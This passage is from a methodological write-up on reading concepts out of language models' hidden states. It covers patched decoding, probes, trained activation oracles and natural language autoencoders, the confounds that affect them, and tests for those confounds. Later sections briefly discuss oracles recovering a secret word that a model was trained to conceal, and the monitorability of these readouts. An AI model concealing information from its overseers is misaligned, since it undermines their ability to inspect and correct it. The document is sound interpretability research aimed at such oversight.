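Forced choice on the output is 66 percentage points more accurate than free naming from the hidden state. If we first add a list of choices when reading the hidden state, accuracy rises by 50 points, and switching to the output adds another 16. If we switch to the output first, accuracy rises by 60 points, and the list adds another 6. The share of the gap due to the format therefore depends on the order of the changes. The list helps much more with the hidden state than with the output, which suggests that the state contains information about the colour but the decoding prompt often fails to turn it into a name.

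Guessing explains part of the advantage of the list. If the model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the answer, Cohen's kappa gives the share of answers it knows. With two options, a score of 80% becomes 60% and 96% becomes 92%. After this correction, the list still helps with the hidden state, but by 30 points instead of 50. The broccoli example shows that models don't always guess evenly, so the experimenter should also vary the source prompt. Each noun then needs 18 prompts, which cover three colour conditions (usual, unusual and none), two places of reading, and three ways of asking (free naming and two orders of the list).

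The lower row also depends on how well the decoding prompt works. The experimenter can check this by patching in the state for the word "purple" itself. If the model can't name the colour even then, its failure with the broccoli state doesn't show that the state lacks information about the colour.

Finally, the experimenter should compare the results item by item. The table below lists common patterns. Most have more than one possible cause, so the last column gives a test that would help identify the cause.

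| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The answer changes with the order of the options | Preference for a position | Average the log-probability differences over the orders |
| The same wrong word appears for many concepts | Default word | Ask again without the text or the patch |
| The wrong answer is the usual one for that item | Prior for the item | Use sources with the usual answer, an unusual one and none |
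| A list works but free naming fails on the same hidden state | Difficulty finding the name, or help from the list | Keep the list and patch in a state from another text |
| The output is right but the hidden state fails in both formats | Wrong token or layer, or a weak decoding prompt | Read other tokens and patch in a state for the concept's own name |
| The hidden state is right but the output fails in both formats | Information the model doesn't use, or a misunderstood question | Reword the question, then replace the state and see whether the answer changes |
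| Only one layer or wording gives agreement | Choice made after seeing the results | Test the same choice on new texts |
| The output ranks the items backwards in every order and wording | The model takes real cues as evidence for the wrong answer | Use texts in which those cues have the opposite meaning |

### When answers don't follow the hidden states

If the output still fails after the experimenter has reworded the question and varied the options, the model may hold information that its answers don't use. Laubrock's study provides detailed evidence that this can happen. It covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along with post-trained versions, which their developers had trained further to work as assistants. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, some by humans and some by AI.

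For each text, Laubrock measured the log-probability of "AI" minus that of "human" in both orders. He also trained linear probes to classify the texts from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. He expressed both results as sensitivity,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A),$$

where $A$ is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $A$ is 0.5, $d'$ is zero. If $A$ is 0.83, $d'$ is about 1.35. A negative value means that the scores tend to rank the texts backwards.

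| Texts | Probes, median | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but many of the answers were close to chance or ranked the texts backwards. A general preference for "human" can't explain the backwards rankings, because it would lower every text's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

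Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by 0.34 on average across the six model families, but the size of the change depended on the prompt's wording. Laubrock compared each family's base and post-trained models on each kind of text, and sensitivity fell with all three prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

The hidden states at the text's own tokens changed much less. A probe trained on these states in one version of a model worked almost as well in the other version, with an average loss of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9.

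Laubrock then exchanged hidden states between two versions of Apertus 1.5 8B, using the textbook summaries. Sensitivity was 0.43 in the base model and −0.04 after the first stage of post-training. Copying the base model's states at the text tokens into the post-trained model at layer 16 barely changed its sensitivity (−0.11), but copying the states at the question that followed the text raised it to 0.41. This is good evidence that, by the middle of the network, the two versions differed mainly in how they used the text to answer the question. In the lower layers, the text states accounted for part of the difference, so post-training had also somewhat changed how the model represented the text.

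The probes don't show that the models had formed a concept of AI authorship. A classifier using only word frequencies reached a sensitivity of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the median probe. The useful features also varied between kinds of text. In the two Gemma models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages backwards, with a median sensitivity of −0.46. A model could therefore apply one consistent rule that works for newspapers but not for chats.

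Laubrock tested this by fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts, mixed with 20,000 ordinary conversations. The answers' sensitivity rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. A probe could still classify the chats about as well as before (1.32, against 1.42 in the base model). Training with random labels didn't produce these improvements. The new answers to the chats closely followed the scores from a news probe fitted to the base model, even though those scores ranked the chats backwards. Post-training can therefore teach a model to use information it already represents, and the model may then apply it where it doesn't work.

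The same study included statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a sensitivity of −0.88. After the first stage of post-training, its sensitivity rose to 4.54, the maximum for this test. The same stage raised OLMo 2's sensitivity from 0.80 to 3.36.

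In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's states from the post-trained model into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. Post-training had therefore changed the statement's representation in a way that affected the answer. The probes at the last token were perfect both before and after post-training, so they couldn't show whether the representation had become easier for the model to use.

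Both tasks require a two-way judgement. They show that a model can fail to use information in its hidden states when it answers, but they don't measure how often this happens when a readout has to identify one concept among thousands. Ranking texts backwards also has no clear equivalent for a question such as which animal spins webs, because "spider" has no single opposite.

### Familiar meanings that interfere with new ones

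In the broccoli experiment, the usual colour seems to interfere when the model decodes the hidden state. Wang's study shows that familiar associations can also interfere when a model works directly from the source prompt. In one prompt, Wang told the model that a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest" and asked for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. Wang then compared the log-probability of "forest" with that of "hospital", which goes with the usual meaning.

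In the control prompt, a word with weak associations, such as "class", replaced "doctor" in both places. The two possible answers stayed the same. Goworek and Dubossarsky had measured how well models follow a redefinition, and this control isolates the effect of the word's familiar meaning. Wang defined interference as

$$\Delta = \left[\log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital})\right]_{\text{class}} - \left[\log P(\text{forest}) - \log P(\text{hospital})\right]_{\text{doctor}}.$$

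For the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, the difference was 16.78 with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.75. Even with "doctor" in the prompt, the model made "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital", so asking it to choose between the two words would not reveal the interference. The choice and the log-probabilities would seem to disagree about whether the familiar meaning had any effect, but both would be correct, because the interference was too weak to change the answer.

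Wang tested 176 redefinitions with four wordings in 11 models. Average interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71, and for each wording when averaged across models. It was generally larger when, without the redefinition, the model had a stronger preference for the familiar answer. This pattern held for arbitrary changes of meaning, words with two senses and technical definitions, but there was no clear relationship when a word took on the meaning of its opposite. The prompts with "doctor" and "class" have the same form, so the form of the question can't explain the difference between them. The model's associations with "doctor" are a much better explanation.

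The broccoli state may similarly have lost some of its information about "purple" before Gong and colleagues copied it. They chose where to patch by using the logit lens to compare the scores for the two colours at each layer, averaging the results over all the nouns. Calculating the difference separately for each noun would help identify cases where the state already favoured the usual colour.

In five small models, Wang also copied hidden states from the control prompts into the prompts with familiar words, but only for words redefined as their opposites. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, copying the states at three positions restored the new answer's advantage by lowering the familiar answer's score by 3.72, while the new answer's score barely changed (+0.17). When one of the three states came from a different item, the familiar answer's score fell more, by 6.02, but the new answer's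 score fell by 8.04, so its advantage became smaller than it had been before the patch. A lower score for "green" alone therefore doesn't show that correcting a readout has recovered "purple", and an experimenter should check the two scores separately.

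## How readouts can agree and still be wrong

Readouts that share a source of error can agree on a wrong answer, and an experimenter who investigates only disagreements will miss the error. Concept readouts have two likely sources of shared error. They may all work from the same text, because a hidden state can retain enough of the source prompt for patched decoding to recover it. They may also rely on the same priors, because the model that decodes the state is usually the one that answers the questions. In either case, the readouts can agree even if the state doesn't contain the concept.

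### When both readouts give the typical answer

Suppose 100 texts each mention the colour of an object. In 80 of them the object has its typical colour, and in the other 20 an unusual one, such as purple broccoli. Two readouts always give the object's typical colour, whatever colour the text mentions. They agree on all 100 texts and are right on 80, but neither has read a colour from the hidden state. If there were only two possible colours, two readouts with this accuracy and independent errors would agree on 68% of the texts.

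Cohen's kappa doesn't reveal the problem. If the typical colours are ten different ones, each equally common, chance agreement is 10% and kappa is (1 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 1. Kappa corrects for a default answer that is the same for every item, such as "apple", but not for one that changes with the object. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of text shows the problem, because accuracy is 100% for typical colours and 0% for unusual ones.

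Real readouts are more likely to use the state some of the time. Suppose each one reads the colour correctly for half of the texts, independently of the other, and otherwise gives the typical colour. Both are right on all 80 typical texts. On the 20 unusual ones, both read the colour correctly in 5 cases, only one does in 10, and neither does in 5, where both give the typical colour. The readouts therefore agree on 90 texts and are right on 85 of those, or 94%. But they agree on only 10 of the unusual texts and are right on half of those.

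### A baseline that sees only the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether readouts of hidden states reveal anything that a model couldn't work out from the source text. They used six tasks from earlier studies of patched decoding, such as naming a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. In one example, the source text mentions the New Zealand fifty-cent coin and the decoding prompt asks for the official currency of "x".

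They compared two readouts with a text-only baseline, in which a model received the source text and the question but no hidden state. One readout was ordinary patched decoding, which used only the state at the last token. The other was latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the decoding model to answer questions about hidden states and gives it the states at every token. In the main comparison, the decoding model was the same as the model under study, except for the training that LIT added. The table shows the average accuracy over the six tasks.

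| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patched decoding | 38% | 27% |

LIT did significantly better than the text-only baseline on the two tasks about athletes in Llama, but neither readout beat the baseline on average.

Patched decoding still relied on the state to identify the country, because the decoding prompt never mentioned New Zealand. As in the earlier attribute tests, though, the state could have identified only the country, and "dollar" could have come from the decoding model.

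One-word identification is also a text-only method in this sense, because the model reads the text and answers a question about it. If it agrees with patched decoding, the experimenter still has to check whether the decoding model also inferred the concept from the text.

### Many attempts at one answer

Li and colleagues kept the lenient scoring of the original Patchscopes tests, which counts an answer as correct if patching into any decoding layer produces it. In Llama, this gave patched decoding 32 attempts for each source layer, while the text-only model had one. They averaged the scores over source layers 1 to 15. When they took the state only from layer 15 and patched it only into the first layer, patched decoding in Llama averaged about 10%.

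With this many attempts, a very poor guesser can seem competent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} = 27.5\%.$$

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a test about invented people's favourite sports and board games. Patched decoding scored 24% for sports and 27% for games, while the text-only model scored 3% and 0%. When they ran the text-only model 32 times and counted an answer as right if any run produced it, it scored 19% on both. Most of patched decoding's advantage may have come from its extra attempts.

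The exact scores are also uncertain. When the researchers ran the Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average for patched decoding rose from 38% to 49%, which they attribute to non-determinism in the computation. This 11-percentage-point change is large compared with many differences between readouts, although 49% is still well below the text-only score.

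### Recovering the text from the hidden states

A model that doesn't receive the source text might still reconstruct it from the hidden states. Li and colleagues trained separate models to do this, using 8.8 million passages from the web. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how closely the word sequences in two texts match on a scale from 0 to 100. When the trained models received the layer 15 states at every token, BLEU was about 95 for both Llama and Ministral. When they received only the state at the last token, it was at most 13.

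Text reconstructed from a single state often kept the kind of statement but got the names wrong. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and the sister of Percy and Eric Snow became the sister of Michael and Joe Swan. Both were reconstructed accurately from the states at every token.

The researchers then gave the reconstructed texts to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the questions from the six tasks. Its average accuracy was 64% with reconstructions from all the tokens, the same as for LIT and for the original texts. With reconstructions from a single state, accuracy was about 30% for the better of the two reconstruction models. Patched decoding did better than this when allowed all its attempts (38%), but much worse with one pair of layers (10%).

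These results show that a decoding model could answer by recovering the text, but they don't prove that it does. The reconstruction models were trained extensively to recover text, whereas ordinary patched decoding involves no such training. The objection is more serious for trained decoders, especially if their training rewards them for describing the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a method in which one model describes a hidden state in English and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Before the main training, both models learn from pairs of a state and a summary of the text that came before it, so the model that writes the descriptions starts out as a summariser of the input.

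### Separating the knowledge of two models

If the decoding model can supply the answer itself, the experimenter needs to test it on facts that only the model under study has learned. Li and colleagues created 72 fictional people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. They fine-tuned the model under study on about 36,000 biographies and interviews, but did not show these to the decoding model. The source prompt was "My name is" followed by the person's name, so it stated none of the attributes.

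The data came in three versions. In the first, the attributes were plausible for the name. In the second, the attributes were shuffled among the people. In the third, both the names and the attributes were invented. The table shows how often each method gave the country that Llama had learned.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patched decoding | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz, Pakistan | 36% | 17% | 72% |
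| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, France | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, Veloria | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% on the plausible version does not show that it had read what the model had learned about each person. The researchers also took states from the model that had learned the shuffled facts and scored LIT's answers against the original, plausible countries. LIT scored 94%, giving answers such as "Pakistan" when the model had learned "France".

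Li and colleagues conclude that the decoding model relied on its own knowledge. This is likely, but the model under study came from the same base model, so its state may still have linked the name with Pakistan after the fine-tuning. If so, LIT read a real association, though not the one the researchers had taught. Asking the original base model to guess the country would often produce the same answer, but this agreement would not show what the fine-tuned model had learned either.

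The zeros for the invented version are harder to interpret. The model under study had learned the facts, since it gave the right country 86% of the time when completing a sentence about where the person was from. But a prompt such as "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not require it to retrieve the country, so the state may not have contained the country. The decoding model also had to write "Veloria", a word it had never seen. Listing the invented countries in the decoding prompt would show whether it failed because it could not produce the name.

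In a larger version with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, the researchers also trained the decoding model on facts about 160 of the people. For the other 40, patched decoding averaged 35% accuracy and LIT 24%. The researchers then took states from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on any of these people, and used names that the decoding model had been trained on. The averages were 37% and 27%. With so few possible answers, some of the correct ones must be guesses. Even so, the readouts can score this well when the model they are supposed to describe has no information about these people.

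Another experiment is closer to identifying an unnamed concept. The source prompt listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is", and the decoding model had to complete the name. When both models had learned the shuffled facts, patched decoding from layers 20 to 31 produced the full name in 15% to 19% of cases. When the decoding model had learned the plausible facts instead, it never produced the full name, but it produced part of it in up to 14% of cases, mostly from the last few layers. The final state has to predict the next word, the first name, so the decoding model can repeat that name but must have learned who the person is to add the surname.

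### Tests for a shared cause

Four tests can help identify what two readouts have in common. The expected result of each test depends on whether the readout uses what the model has worked out, recovers the text and answers from it, or only identifies the subject and gives the typical answer for that subject.

| Test | Uses what the model worked out | Recovers the text | Gives the typical answer |
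|---|---|---|---|
| The text states an unusual answer | Unusual answer | Unusual answer | Typical answer |
| The experimenter inserts a state from another item | The other item's answer | The other item's answer | The other item's typical answer |
| The text doesn't contain the answer, but the model has learned it | Right answer | No better than the text-only baseline | Typical answer |
| The two models have learned different facts | The studied model's fact | The decoding model's fact | The decoding model's typical answer |

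**Unusual answers.** Scored separately, these items expose typical answers but not text recovery, since the word "purple" is in the text.

If a readout's output stays the same when the model's state is swapped for another, the output came from the decoding prompt or from a general default. If the output changes, the readout depends on the state, but it may be using the wrong information in it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev in which written descriptions picked out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. A description could pass such a test by mentioning an unusual word from the text. Chalnev did not take the result as evidence that the descriptions were good, and simple linear probes classified the same states better than the decoder did.

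Swaps are more informative if the experimenter chooses pairs that separate the concept from the wording. For the web text, one partner could describe a spider in entirely different words, and another could keep most of the wording but describe a silkworm. A readout of the concept should be the same for the two spider texts and different for the silkworm text.

A text-only baseline should have the same number of attempts and the same length limit as the readout, and only the text up to the token where the experimenter reads the state. If the baseline answers 90% of the items correctly, a readout that also scores 90% provides no evidence of anything beyond the text. The experimenter then needs questions that the baseline can't answer.

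*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes a way to write such questions. One model splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes questions about the second part. The questions are meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but might be answerable from the hidden states. A related task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 on this task when given only the final state, and 2.10 when given the states from the last 50 tokens. The second score was higher than that of a model given the full text, which is some evidence that the states added information.

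Using a decoding model with different knowledge can help show whether an answer came from the original model or from the decoder. A decoder from another model family often breaks the readout altogether. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to interpret Llama's states, it averaged about 8% on the six tasks, compared with 64% when Llama interpreted its own. A fine-tuned copy of the original model is more practical. For example, the experimenter could teach the copy that New Zealand's currency is the crown and then have it decode a state from the original. An answer of "crown" must come from the copy. An answer of "dollar" is better evidence that the original supplied the currency, provided the copy outputs "crown" when it is given the text.

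Li and colleagues suggest a version that needs no new facts. The experimenter finds texts on which the two models answer differently, then checks whether the decoding model changes its answer when it receives the other model's state.

Repeating the same readout can remove random errors, but it doesn't replace these tests. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle correctly named the secret word that another model had learned to conceal in 46.6% of cases. When at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, which happened in 19.4% of cases, the oracle was right 94.3% of the time. Agreement indicated accuracy here because the oracle's wrong answers usually differed from one another. But in the colour example, all ten samples could return "green" for the purple broccoli.

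### When recovering the text is the right result

Supporters of these readouts can reply that recovering the input is a legitimate result if the question is what a hidden state retains. Li and colleagues partly agree, since their six tasks can show whether processing has lost information about the input. For instance, if the prompt contains "purple", the state at "broccoli" may or may not retain it. A readout that recovers "purple" from that state correctly shows that the state retained it, even though anyone could have read the word in the prompt.

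The reply is strongest for a single state, because some details are lost and those that remain are therefore informative. The reconstruction that kept the year 2005 but replaced the stadium's name suggests that the final state identified the year more clearly than the place, although the reconstruction model may also have contributed to the difference. Almost the whole text can be recovered from the states of all the tokens, so that result is weak evidence of which parts the model has singled out.

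The reply doesn't apply to a concept that the model has to infer, because a decoding model that recovers "the animal that spins webs" can infer "spider" on its own. Claims about what a model learned in training, or what it will do next, also require evidence beyond the input.

The best evidence that some readouts go beyond the text comes from cases where the text doesn't contain the answer. In the secret-word test, the prompts and replies did not reveal the word, yet the oracles trained by Karvonen and colleagues named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used hidden states. Always guessing the same word would be right for at most one model in 20, or 5%.

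They also ran a model on the same prompt before and after fine-tuning and gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of states. The subtraction should cancel out most of the prompt's content. In one case, the prompt was about something harmless, but the oracle identified that the fine-tuning had involved risky financial advice, which it could not have done by reconstructing the prompt.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". Descriptions of their hidden states contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested, even though the method had been trained only on the original models. But these models had learned to give hints, and in the earlier secret-word experiments a second model guessed the word from the hints alone more than half the time.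 If the texts included hints, the result would still need a text-only baseline.

Even a readout that goes beyond the text can mix correct information with invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training made descriptions of hidden states more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more details that the context didn't support. A correct prediction of the model's later answer supports only the part of the description that the prediction depends on. For example, "a spider hunting at night" could correctly predict that the model will say the animal has eight legs, but this would be no evidence that the model had represented the hunting or the night.
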